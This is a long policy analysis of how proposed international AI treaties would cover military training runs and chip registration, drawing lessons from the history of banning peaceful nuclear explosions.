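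Article XI is a less obvious risk because it preserves each state's right to make national rules based on criteria other than computation, including "the domains in which the artificial intelligence can be applied". Miotti evidently meant to let states be stricter, but the condition that national rules must not interfere with the treaty appears only in the next paragraph, which covers a different set of rules. A state could therefore claim that Article XI protects its right to exempt, say, logistics by national law.

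Scholefield and colleagues propose the most complete wording. Their treaty would apply to models from "the private and public sectors for civilian or military use". This lists the developer's sector separately from the model's use, so it covers all four combinations, including a private firm that trains a model for an army. However, they write that the treaty would "ideally" have this scope. That word is reasonable in a policy paper, but in a treaty it would make the scope a goal rather than a requirement.

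### Leaving purpose out and presuming the worst

The MIRI draft relies on general wording to cover military training. Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whatever the resulting model is for. Under Article IV, each Party agrees not to conduct runs above the limit and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. The promise about the Party's own conduct binds its armed forces, because international law treats the acts of an army, a ministry or an intelligence service as acts of the state.

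General wording avoids the problem of incomplete lists. Under Miotti's text, a government might claim that policing or intelligence work is exempt because it is neither civilian nor military, a claim that would gain it nothing under the MIRI draft. A treaty that doesn't mention the military may also be easier to get through a legislature, because no article states that foreigners will have authority over the country's armed forces.

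However, if the text does not mention military training, the agency's authority over it is open to interpretation. A defence ministry could point to the EU's AI Act, which exempts military AI (Aguirre lists this among the Act's flaws), and argue that governments expect rules on AI to exclude defence unless the text includes it.

The rest of the MIRI draft answers this fairly well. Article VII provides for different monitoring at sites that are sensitive for national security, which would be unnecessary if those sites were exempt. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues list classified data among the sensitive material that the agency's staff might encounter in training data. They also accept that militaries may not want any monitoring of their data centres, but insist on verifying that no dangerous AI work happens there. Because the commentary is not treaty text, negotiators who want to rely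 on it should formally adopt it as part of the record or move the point into an article.

The book draft and the MIRI draft both add a presumption, a rule that treats one fact as true once someone has proved another. AI development that violates the limits in Article IV without the agency's explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The presumption matters for the articles that depend on aim, since Article IV already bans runs above the limit whatever their aim. Article I forbids states to seek superintelligence. Article XII of the book draft lets other states respond to credible evidence of activities "aimed at" developing it, in the last resort with sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware.

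Under the presumption, evidence about chips and running time is enough, and nobody has to prove what the military intended. Without it, the purpose of a training run would matter again. A defence ministry could admit to the run, accept a reprimand and insist that nobody intended to build superintelligence.

This rule is harsh because outside estimates of a run's size can be wrong by a factor of two, and a ministry that trained a translation model slightly over the limit by mistake would be in the same legal position as one racing to build superintelligence. The accused state can explain itself during dispute resolution, but Article II gives it no right to rebut the assumption. However, the book draft requires protective actions to be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, to come after milder measures such as sanctions.

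A drafter could let the state rebut the presumption within a fixed time, with the burden of proof on the state. But the parties would then be arguing about purpose again, over evidence that a defence ministry would be very reluctant to disclose. A workable compromise would let rebuttal affect how other states may respond, but not whether the training run was a breach.

The word "limits" in the presumption also creates a loophole. Suppose a state secretly trains a military model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It has broken its duty to report the run in advance, but it can argue that the presumption does not apply because it stayed within the limit. Replacing "limits" with "requirements" would rule out this argument.

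A ministry could also try to avoid the limits by paying a contractor to do the training. If the contractor is in a member state, that state must stop the run, but if it is elsewhere, the ministry could argue that it did not "conduct" the run and that the firm was outside its jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem for research. Article VIII of their draft forbids states to fund, procure or host prohibited research, and they give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Article IV, which covers training, has no such list. The general duty in Article I not to engage in activities that advance towards superintelligence might fill the gap, but adding the same verbs to Article IV would be safer.

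The MIRI draft also puts many duties in the present tense. Each Party "does not develop" superintelligence, whereas the book draft uses "shall not". A state trying to avoid the duty could argue that the sentence describes its policy without binding it. The argument is poor, but "shall" would prevent it with no drawback.

Aguirre relies on national law to impose the caps. "Jurisdictions hosting AI systems" would limit the computation behind any AI model's output, and governments would make agreements "to stop themselves". This wording does not obviously exempt armed forces, but a legislature that imposes a cap can also exempt its own army from it. Aguirre's technical backstop would be harder to exempt an army from. A chip could carry a meter that stops it after a licensed amount of computation until a "governor" renews the licence, and several governments could share that role so that none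 could renew its own. The meter would work the same way in military and civilian use. It would not constrain a state that makes its own chips without meters, or whose suppliers leave them out of military orders.

Scher and colleagues expect that in practice several agreements would each cover part of their draft, as happened with nuclear weapons. Each would then need its own scope clause. A strong presumption in a treaty on training would not help inspectors if their access to chips depended on another treaty that covered only civilian sites.

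A clause that combined the better features of these texts could still be short:

> No Party shall conduct, commission, fund or assist a training run above the limit, or permit one in any place under its jurisdiction or control. Every Article of this Treaty applies to all persons and bodies, including armed forces, intelligence services and police, whatever the purpose of the training.

The general words set the scope. The list after "including" makes clear that the clause covers the bodies most likely to claim an exemption, but the clause is not limited to them. The second sentence applies to every article, so nobody can draw conclusions from a word that appears in one article but not in another. "Control" covers a military base on foreign soil. Some governments would find this text harder to sign than one that never mentions their armed forces. But a government that refuses to sign it may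 well not intend to apply the treaty to its forces, and the other parties are better off learning that during the negotiations.

### Exceptions for safe activities

The MIRI draft allows exceptions based on the activity rather than on who carries it out. Under Article IV(4), the agency may authorise exceptions for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exception can permit a training run above the ban threshold under the agency's oversight, or create a presumption of approval for a smaller run that would otherwise need case-by-case permission. Either the United States or China could veto an exception. The book draft has nearly the same list but requires a two-thirds vote of the agency's council.

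The exceptions require the agency to consider what a model is for, which the rest of the treaty avoids. MIRI describes them as covering specialised runs for "narrow safety or medical purposes". The listed activities also do not separate civilian from military work. A network that steers a lorry around obstacles could steer a supply convoy or an armed vehicle, and a system that ranks patients by urgency could work in a field hospital.

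Article IV(4) does not prevent a defence ministry from applying for a carve-out. This is consistent, because military purpose should not affect whether a training run is forbidden or permitted. The Director-General would have to judge whether the training could contribute to superintelligence, and the driving software for an armed vehicle might be lethal without posing that risk. Some states would dislike an international agency authorising the training of a weapon's software, so a drafter could add that authorisation does not imply approval of the later use, which would remain a matter for other treaties.

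An exception by activity and an exemption for defence both depend on purpose, but they differ in who decides and when. A defence exemption lets the government decide whether its own project qualifies, and the agency never sees it. Article IV(4) requires the government to apply before training, leaves the decision to someone else, and continues oversight during any run above the ban's compute limit. A government therefore gains much less by relabelling a project.

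The paragraph still gives no criteria for "safe", and it allows exceptions for whole activities, so a state could describe a large general planning model as research on self-driving vehicles and claim an existing one. The agency would have more control if it authorised individual training runs, each tied to the code and data the applicant declared. Retraining the finished model for another task is a smaller worry, because the limit on post-training would still apply.

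### Letting one multinational project exceed the limit

Some proposals would make an exception based on ownership, for a single international project. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Bilge's blueprint would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would also study how to align AI with human values. Even the laboratory would be banned from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Akash Wasil have proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, to develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would assign work above a "tolerable" level of risk to a joint laboratory, but they do not define that level in FLOP. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter from 2023, calls for a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, the European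 particle-physics centre.

Miotti's treaty text does not mention the consortium, but it might include something similar. Article VI makes the new agency responsible for researching "highly powerful" AI systems, and allows the moratorium to end once the agency has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI safely. The text does not make clear whether the agency may exceed the limit to obtain that evidence, and the drafters should specify this. The duties in Article II fall on states, and the agency is not a state, but its computers would have to be in some country, which would have promised to prohibit all such development.

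Scholefield and colleagues recommend no exemption for an international research institute, though supporters of one have reasonable arguments. Researchers may need capable models to learn how to control them, and rivals who share one project have less reason to race each other. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the view that a joint laboratory could draw technical talent to the institutions that oversee the agreement.

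Scher and colleagues believe the danger comes from building a system that nobody knows how to control. They point out that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". If they are right, a multinational staff does not remove the danger. The exemption is also hard to defend. If training above the limit is safe enough for the consortium, governments will ask why they may not do it for their own critical projects, and if it isn't, the consortium should not be doing it either.

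That dilemma is less decisive than it looks. A well-guarded laboratory with no competitors could take more care over each run than a company or an army in a race, and one project has fewer chances to fail than ten. The exemption is therefore more persuasive to someone who attributes most of the danger to haste and rivalry than to someone who attributes most of it to the training method itself.

Military use makes the exemption harder to defend. The joint project would hold the most capable models, and its members would want them for defence. Two allied defence ministries could also claim the exemption by describing a shared programme as multinational. A drafter who accepts the exemption should therefore name the one project it covers, rather than define a class of projects, and state whether any member may take a copy of that project's models.

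Aguirre doubts that any existing institution could house such work without provoking an attack. Rival states would see the system as a threat to them if someone else controlled it, and to everyone if nobody did. Aguirre would still endorse *A Narrow Path*, a plan to send all frontier AI development through one international body, but thinks it would take even more political will than national caps. Scher and colleagues include a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions. The project would therefore come after the ban, so nobody would have to defend an exemption for it while the limits are in force.

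### A defence ministry's logistics model

Suppose a defence ministry wants a model to forecast demand for spare parts, route supplies and schedule transport. It plans to train the model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s about three months at 40% utilisation. The ministry calls the model narrow and says it is unrelated to superintelligence.

Under Miotti's text, the run is illegal if every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, because it is military development above the limit and the draft has no exception for narrow systems. But under Miotti's 32-bit count, the same run in 8-bit precision could count as only 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP and fall into the lower tier. The treaty has no provision on military work in that tier, and the ministry's own government writes the "appropriate regulations" that the ministry has to follow. These two gaps together could allow the project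 to proceed, though neither would be enough alone.

The MIRI draft allows no such discount, so the run exceeds the limit whatever precision it uses. The ministry's best argument comes from Article VIII, under which application-specific "research and development" is "permitted and encouraged". It would say that logistics is an application and training a model is development. That reading would make Article IV(4) almost redundant, because a medical or self-driving model would never need a carve-out if Article VIII already permitted it at any size. Lawyers avoid interpretations that make a clause pointless. Still, an easy precaution would be to state that Article VIII permits no run that Article IV prohibits.

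The ministry could instead apply for a carve-out, but the United States or China could block it. If it trains without one, the presumption applies and its logistics model legally counts as an attempt at superintelligence. The book draft leads to the same result more directly. Its article on research restricts work that improves the methods behind frontier models or makes AI more efficient to develop or use, with no allowance for specific applications.

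A smaller run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP would fall below the ban in both drafts, but the ministry would have to report it. Under the MIRI draft, the ministry would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Under the book draft, the run would count as approved if the agency did not reply within 30 days, unless it had asked for more time. An overworked agency could therefore let a military run through by default, so a failure to reply should count as refusal, at least for runs by states.

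Under Bilge's blueprint, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only the joint laboratory could carry out a training run of the original run's size. The ministry could not train the model itself, whatever the model's purpose. It might ask the laboratory to do so, and the members would then have to decide whether the laboratory should do defence work.

In Scholefield and colleagues' own treaty, national AI safety institutes would set the threshold. If they set it below 3 × 10²⁴, the ministry's model would have to pass an audit, and evidence that it was narrow could help it pass. But Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, with other countries accepting the results. An institute of the same government would then test a defence ministry's model, and naming military models in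 the scope clause achieves little if no foreigner examines them.

Under Aguirre's proposal, the ministry would not have to report the training, because reporting is required only from 10²⁵ FLOP and the cap is 10²⁷. It would have to report the model if it ran at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of 1,000 H100s. The model's narrowness would help the ministry elsewhere in the scheme, since narrow systems can qualify for protection from the strictest liability.

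None of these texts exempts a model because the ministry calls it military. Calling it "narrow" would help the ministry more, because that label can support a carve-out, a successful audit or lighter liability. Someone other than the ministry therefore needs to test that claim, preferably before training starts.

The size of the run is some evidence against the ministry. By the usual formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after training on five trillion tokens, which is about a third of the text used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 and far more than an army's supply records are likely to contain. Scher and colleagues give the same figure, 3 × 10²⁴, for DeepSeek-V3, a general language model. The ministry might truthfully reply that it trained on simulated supply operations or passed over the same records many times. An agency could check by examining a sample of the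 data, so a carve-out for a narrow model should require the applicant to show the data before the run.

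## How peaceful nuclear explosions came to be banned with the rest

Nuclear negotiators spent almost forty years on whether a state could do something that a treaty forbade for military ends by saying that its purpose was civilian. The AI question is similar, except that the label that might exempt an activity is "military". The nuclear dispute was about peaceful nuclear explosions, which are set off for civilian aims such as digging a canal or extracting gas. In the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, the negotiators decided against an exception. Article I, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), commits each state "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The last four words cover every purpose, so those enforcing the treaty don't have to determine what an explosion was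 for.

### Two programmes with modest results

The US Atomic Energy Commission began Project Plowshare in 1957. Its planners hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig harbours and canals, and to crack deep rock so that gas or oil would flow out. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* lists 27 tests between December 1961 and May 1973. Fifteen of them were experiments to develop the explosives rather than to try out a use. The largest crater test, Sedan, released as much energy as 104,000 tonnes of TNT.

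The United States never dug a harbour or canal this way. Gas extraction looked more promising, and companies joined the government in three tests. All three increased the flow of gas, but the work had cost about $82 million by 1974, and 25 years of production would have recovered an estimated 15% to 40% of that. The gas also contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, which the public was unlikely to accept even in tiny amounts. Meanwhile, engineers were developing hydraulic fracturing, which needed no nuclear explosive. The government officially ended Plowshare in 1977. *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* concludes that nobody had shown that large-scale nuclear excavation was feasible.

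The Soviet programme was much larger. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, counts 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988.

| Soviet use | Explosions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic sounding of the Earth's crust and mantle | 39 | A large body of geological data |
| Underground storage for the gas industry | 25 | Useful, but almost half the salt cavities at two sites failed |
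| Producing heavy elements | 13 | Unlikely to match the output of reactors |
| Increasing oil production | 12 | Favourable reports, but no industrial use |
| Craters for reservoirs, dams and a canal | 10 | A lake that still watered cattle in the 1990s; the canal was never dug |
| Increasing gas production | 9 | Favourable reports, but no industrial use |
| Closing runaway gas wells | 5 | Four successes |
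| Other | 9 | Mostly one or two trials of each idea |

Nordyke, a former director at the American laboratory where Plowshare began, thinks that several of these uses were worth their cost. But peaceful explosions make an economic difference only if a country uses them widely, and each one leaves a site with radioactive material that somebody must monitor indefinitely. Russia has more than 100 of these sites.

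### Why a canal explosive doubles as a weapon test

Peaceful nuclear explosives differ somewhat from warheads. Those used to dig canals need to limit fallout, so their designers prefer to get less of the energy from splitting heavy atoms and more from fusing light ones. An explosive for a gas well must be narrow enough to fit down the hole. But the physics is the same, and Nordyke argues that learning to make better peaceful devices would directly help a laboratory make better weapons.

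A laboratory could test a new idea for a bomb component by putting it in a nuclear explosive used to dig a canal, even with no measuring instruments nearby. The designers may need only the size of the explosion, or an analysis of microscopic debris, to learn whether the idea worked. Foreign observers at the site would learn much less, because they would not know what the designers were trying to do. They could confirm that the explosion dug a canal, but could not stop it from also serving as an experiment. Under a ban that covered only weapon tests, a state with a canal programme would gain knowledge that the others had given up.

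The Atomic Energy Commission expected civilian industry to use peaceful nuclear explosives eventually, but it kept the early programme secret because their designs were very similar to those of military devices.

American laboratories considered four remedies in 1958. A state could use any device, with observers but no instruments. It could deposit existing devices in an international store before the ban began, use only devices supplied by its rival, or open its own devices to inspection. At test-ban talks in Geneva in January 1959, the United States proposed using stored devices, or new ones if the other parties could examine their insides and detailed drawings.

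Soviet officials had attacked Plowshare as a "cover" for continued bomb tests, but said they would accept peaceful explosions if each side had an equal number and handed over its blueprints. In March 1961 the United States agreed to full disclosure. Nobody tried this arrangement, because the Soviet Union resumed weapon testing that September and the conference ended in January 1962.

Both methods had a serious drawback. Using stored devices would have prevented anyone from advancing weapon design, but it would also have kept engineers from using the cleaner explosives that a canal required. Disclosure would have allowed new designs, but it would have taught a rival how they worked.

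Even decades later, outsiders can't always tell what a peaceful explosion was for. In 1969 and 1970 the Soviet Union set off three explosions east of the Caspian Sea, officially to study craters for storing water. There is no report that anyone tried to use the craters. Newspapers later ran unconfirmed stories that the real aim was to find a site for testing very large weapons, and Nordyke considers that consistent with the history of Soviet testing.

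### From the 1963 test ban to India's explosion

The first test-ban treaty, signed in Moscow in 1963, prohibited "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* quotes Acting Secretary of State George Ball, who told President Kennedy that the wording covered peaceful explosions because it would be difficult to distinguish them from weapon tests "without additional controls". An exception would therefore have required more inspection than the ban itself. According to Nordyke, the first American draft allowed peaceful explosions by unanimous agreement, but the Soviet negotiators objected and the provision was dropped.

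Underground explosions remained legal unless they spread radioactive debris across a border, so both programmes continued. In January 1965 the Soviet Union used a 140-kiloton explosive to make a reservoir in Kazakhstan, and American and Japanese monitors detected radioactivity over Japan. The United States thought the explosion was a weapon test that had leaked by accident, and asked for an explanation. The Soviet Union denied that significant debris could have left its territory, and the United States eventually dropped the matter.

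The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, was less clear. Article 18 allows peaceful nuclear explosions if they comply with the other articles, "particularly articles 1 and 5". Article 1 forbids states to make or possess nuclear weapons, and Article 5 defines a weapon broadly enough to include a device for digging a canal. The treaty could therefore be read as letting members build nuclear explosives for civil engineering, or only as letting them ask a nuclear power to carry out the explosion.

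Richardson's *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Richardson) to the Deputy Secretary*, sent to the Pentagon in about 1970, describes the disagreement over whether the treaty let members make their own peaceful nuclear devices. Brazil had argued during the negotiations that it should. The United States replied that this would nullify Article 1, and the negotiators added a paragraph allowing help from outside states. Washington, Mexico and apparently most other members concluded that the treaty prohibited members from making the devices, while Brazil, Argentina and Nicaragua disagreed. The dispute arose because Article 18 permits peaceful explosions subject to other articles that seem to forbid them. The MIRI draft has a similar weakness, because one article encourages application-specific research while another bans large training runs.

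The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) is clearer, because members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", so calling a device peaceful does not make it legal. In exchange, Article V promises them the potential benefits of peaceful explosions carried out by the nuclear powers. Nordyke says that the United States suggested the article to win over reluctant states such as India, Argentina and Brazil, but *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a negotiating history by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, attributes it to Soviet insistence. Engineers studied a canal across southern Thailand and another from the Mediterranean to a depression in Egypt, but no state without nuclear weapons ever requested an explosion.

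India took part in IAEA technical meetings on peaceful nuclear explosions, where it expressed interest in using them to mine copper. On 18 May 1974 it set off what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion experiment" under the Rajasthan desert. Governments around the world protested and rejected the description, but India was not a party to the NPT, and the 1963 treaty did not ban contained underground explosions. India had shown that it could make a nuclear explosive while denying that it had tested a weapon.

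### The same yield limit for both kinds

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. The Americans wanted the same limit for peaceful explosions. Soviet negotiators wanted either to exempt peaceful explosions or to set a common limit of 400 to 600 kilotons, high enough for a planned canal between the Pechora and Kama rivers. But an exemption would have let either side test a large warhead and claim it was excavation. The two governments applied the 150-kiloton limit to every explosion at the weapon test sites and left explosions elsewhere to a separate treaty.

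That treaty, signed in May 1976, set the same limit for each peaceful device. Several could go off together with a total yield of up to 1,500 kilotons, but if the total exceeded 150 kilotons, the other side could place sensors in nearby holes to measure each explosion. According to Nordyke, no earlier American arms-control agreement had provided for on-site observers. The parties later tightened the rules to require inspection above 35 kilotons and measurement at the site above 50. They ratified both treaties in 1990. The observers' rights were never tested, because neither side carried out a peaceful explosion large enough to bring them in.

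Like a compute threshold, these treaties set the same size limit whatever the explosion's purpose. They also specified which explosions to add together. Under the 1974 treaty, explosions within a circle two kilometres across and within a tenth of a second of each other counted as one test. The MIRI draft has no comparable rule for successive training runs on the same model.

### China's demand for an exception

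By the mid-1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union had largely exchanged positions on exempting peaceful explosions from a test ban. The United States had asked for an exemption in 1958, when its Plowshare programme was new, but opposed one as the programme faded. The Soviet Union argued for one as its own programme grew. When talks on a complete test ban resumed, the chief Soviet negotiator privately suggested using American devices for Soviet projects, giving the United States full access to Soviet designs, or developing the devices jointly. The American delegation showed little interest. On 2 November 1977, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev offered to suspend peaceful explosions for as long as a complete ban lasted. The talks failed for other reasons, and the Soviet programme continued until 1988.

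China began to defend peaceful nuclear explosions when negotiations resumed in 1994, although it had shown no earlier interest in them. It first proposed to ban any nuclear weapon test explosion "which releases nuclear energy", wording that would have left peaceful explosions legal. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that arms control should not obstruct peaceful science, and that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not permanently give up a potentially useful technology. Sha said that strict approval and on-site monitoring would prevent misuse.

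China also relied on Article V of the NPT. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), 41 states led by Australia replied that the promised benefits had not materialised or been demonstrated. A committee of the 1995 NPT conference endorsed that assessment over China's objections, but the conference failed to agree on a final declaration. China kept citing the 1985 endorsement of Article V.

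*Unfinished Business*, a history from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes how other states tried to exploit or settle the dispute. China wanted only the recognised nuclear powers to have the right to peaceful explosions. India proposed extending the right to any state that had already conducted one, which would have included India on the basis of its disputed claim that its 1974 test was peaceful. Iran suggested allowing explosions in exceptional circumstances if four-fifths of the parties agreed. Several governments liked this because they expected that no request would ever succeed.

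Campaigners and some delegations then warned that Iran's proposal could keep weapons design teams working even if nobody ever approved an explosion. A state would have to do research to prepare a request, and its weapons laboratories could claim a right to keep their teams for that work. Most delegations had turned against the proposal by the end of March 1996.

On 6 June China said it would accept a temporary ban. Canada helped draft a compromise that left the prohibition in Article I complete and moved the Chinese request to Article VIII, on reviews of the treaty. Any state may ask a review conference to consider underground peaceful explosions. If the conference agrees by consensus, it must recommend an amendment that would "preclude any military benefits", and the parties must then adopt the amendment by consensus at another conference. In its official commentary, which the Federation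 of American Scientists published as *Article VIII*, the US government said it neither knew of nor foresaw any way to preclude those benefits. If the United States is a party to the treaty and still holds this view, it can block the amendment.

Weak economic returns made the concession easier. Plowshare had ended before the United States began to insist on a ban in the 1977 talks. The Soviet canal had lost support by the time the 1976 treaty was signed, and a trial crater in 1971 had collapsed in ground typical of much of the route. China had no programme to give up. The Soviet Union did give up useful seismic soundings and storage projects, but there were other ways to find and store gas. If nuclear excavation had cut the cost of canals by half or more, as Soviet planners predicted, the states that wanted the benefits promised by Article V would probably have resisted a ban.

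### The ban's legal status in 2026

The 1996 treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists nine that have not ratified it. Of these, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a United Nations resolution on the treaty and said it was not pursuing ratification.

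No global treaty in force therefore forbids every underground peaceful explosion. The 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in the other environments, and the NPT prohibits members without nuclear weapons from having nuclear explosive devices. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

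In practice, governments have mostly refrained from testing. *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026) lists only North Korea as having tested since 1998, most recently in 2017. But in October 2025 President Trump ordered a resumption of testing, although it was initially unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. In February 2026 American officials accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests, and China denied having conducted any.

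### How well the comparison fits AI

A defence ministry trains a large model with the same kinds of chips and methods as a company, much as a canal builder needed nearly the same device as a weapons laboratory. Whatever the model is for, staff learn from a large training run which methods work at that scale, and they can apply that knowledge elsewhere. A military exemption would keep those teams in practice, which is what worried the opponents of Iran's proposal. India's explosion is good evidence that a government will use a convenient label if a treaty, or the lack of one, allows it.

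Ball's reason for including peaceful explosions in the ban also applies to AI training, because an exemption would require inspectors to check a run's purpose as well as its size.

The politics of the two cases are much less alike. The nuclear treaties were meant to restrain weapons, and closing the civilian exception served that aim while restricting only a few engineers and ministries. Closing a military exception for AI would restrict armed forces, which have far more influence over whether a state signs. The ban on peaceful explosions therefore supports the view that exemptions by purpose are easy to abuse, but it gives little reason to expect armed states to give up a military exemption.

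The test ban as a whole is better evidence on that point, because it also required armed forces to give up weapon tests, though they did so late. About 2,000 nuclear tests had taken place by the 1995 NPT conference, 1,051 of them American, according to a United Nations paper prepared for it. President Clinton accepted a complete ban on the understanding that the weapons laboratories would stay open and that the United States could withdraw if it could no longer certify a critical weapon without testing. No government has comparable reason to think that it has already learned what it needs from training AI.

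Civilian AI is also far more valuable than peaceful explosions were. Even allowing for inflation, American companies' investment in AI in 2022 alone was nearly a hundred times what the whole Plowshare gas programme had cost by 1974. States gave up nuclear excavation and lost little. A ban on large training runs could deprive them of medical and scientific advances, and a promise to share the benefits with states that stop training would have to provide more than Article V did. This is a strong objection to a low limit. It is weaker against rules that cover both military and civilian runs but set a high limit or only require runs to be declared.

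Verification is also harder for AI than for nuclear explosions. By the mid-1970s Soviet officials had described 14 peaceful explosions, but *Review of Soviet data on the peaceful uses of nuclear explosions* notes a large number of unidentified seismic events outside the usual weapon test areas. Foreign scientists could therefore detect signs of a secret programme from thousands of kilometres away, even if they could not establish its purpose. The test-ban organisation now has more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests. A training run produces no seismic waves, so under a ban that applies regardless of purpose, inspectors would not need to establish what a run was for but would still have to prove that it happened.

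Even explosions are hard to identify when they are small. The American accusation against China concerns two very small tremors that the monitoring system recorded twelve seconds apart in June 2020. Both were well below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which the system can determine a cause with confidence. The organisation cannot inspect the site because the treaty is not in force.

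The test ban's negotiators could also set the limit at zero, which ended a dispute among the nuclear powers over how small an explosion had to be to be allowed. The Acronym Institute's 1995 account gives the American preference as 1.8 kilograms of TNT equivalent, the reported British one as 40 to 50 kilograms and the reported French one as 100 to 300 tons. An AI treaty cannot set its limit at zero without banning ordinary machine learning, so its parties would have to agree on a number and then defend it as algorithms improve.

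Drafters can still borrow some of the wording. States that accept the 1996 treaty promise "not to carry out" explosions, to "prohibit and prevent" them anywhere under their jurisdiction or control, and not to encourage or take part in them elsewhere. Adapted to training runs, these promises could replace the single word "prohibit" in Miotti's draft and make it harder for a state to get around the ban by using a foreign contractor.

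Article VIII could also be a model for dealing with a reluctant army. The ban would cover military training from the start, but a state could ask a later conference for an exception, which every party would have to approve. A government could then tell its generals that the question was still open, while its rivals could veto any exception. China accepted such an arrangement for peaceful nuclear explosions after demanding an exception for more than two years. It signed the treaty in September 1996 but has still not ratified it.

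## Declaring and consolidating chips, including those held by armed forces

An agency needs a list of the world's AI chips, including military ones, to enforce a limit on training. Article V of the MIRI draft sets out how states would compile that list and keep it accurate, and Appendix D suggests the order of work. Neither has a separate procedure for armed forces.

### From finding a cluster to destroying a chip

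The procedure applies to covered chip clusters, which are sets of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues' examples include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, a pod of 32 Google TPU v6e chips and "every supercomputer". A cluster counts if its chips could train or run AI, even if the owner uses them for something else.

Each government first has to find the clusters in its territory. It can require owners to report them, and check the reports against several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. It can also buy chips, or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips into a monitored building. Payment and compulsory reporting matter most for small clusters, which satellites are unlikely to reveal.

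Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, the state must gather its covered clusters into declared facilities and give the agency a register of them. The register lists the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Article V does not require the register to name a cluster's owner or purpose, so only the location could reveal that a cluster is classified.

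Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Clusters below 1,000 have to move into larger sites, but their owners still own the chips and use them remotely. Inspectors must be able to reach every site, and the draft suggests that each be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. If a state still has too many sites to monitor, the agency can tell it to consolidate further.

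The state then updates the register at least every 90 days. It gives 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, and waits for approval. Inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, the state can move chips first and report the move as soon as practicable. Broken chips count as working until the agency certifies that it has overseen their destruction, which stops a government from declaring chips faulty and then repairing them elsewhere.

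States have long made declarations of this kind. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties listed their capital ships by tonnage, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states have declared 97 production facilities. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear sites.

### Why the largest clusters come first

A single H100 running in 8-bit precision at 50% utilisation would take about 11,700 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban. A cluster of *N* H100-equivalents therefore takes about 11,700 ÷ *N* days. Appendix D uses these times to identify the most urgent clusters.

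| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Starting with the largest clusters also accounts for most chips quickly. According to Epoch AI, the five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

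The targets roughly match the time that the smallest cluster in each band would need for a prohibited run, so larger clusters in the same band could finish more. A cluster with 9,000 H100-equivalents could finish seven before it has to be on the register on Day 10, and one with 99 could finish six before the end of the second year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that working in stages gives states more opportunity to hide chips. They recommend that governments start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect, which would shorten the most dangerous gap.

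The timetable also conflicts with the treaty text. Article V gives states 120 days to register every covered cluster, but Appendix D allows two years to track down those with between 16 and 100 chips. Even an honest government would probably miss the Article V deadline and be in breach, and a government hiding a cluster at an army base could claim it was still searching.

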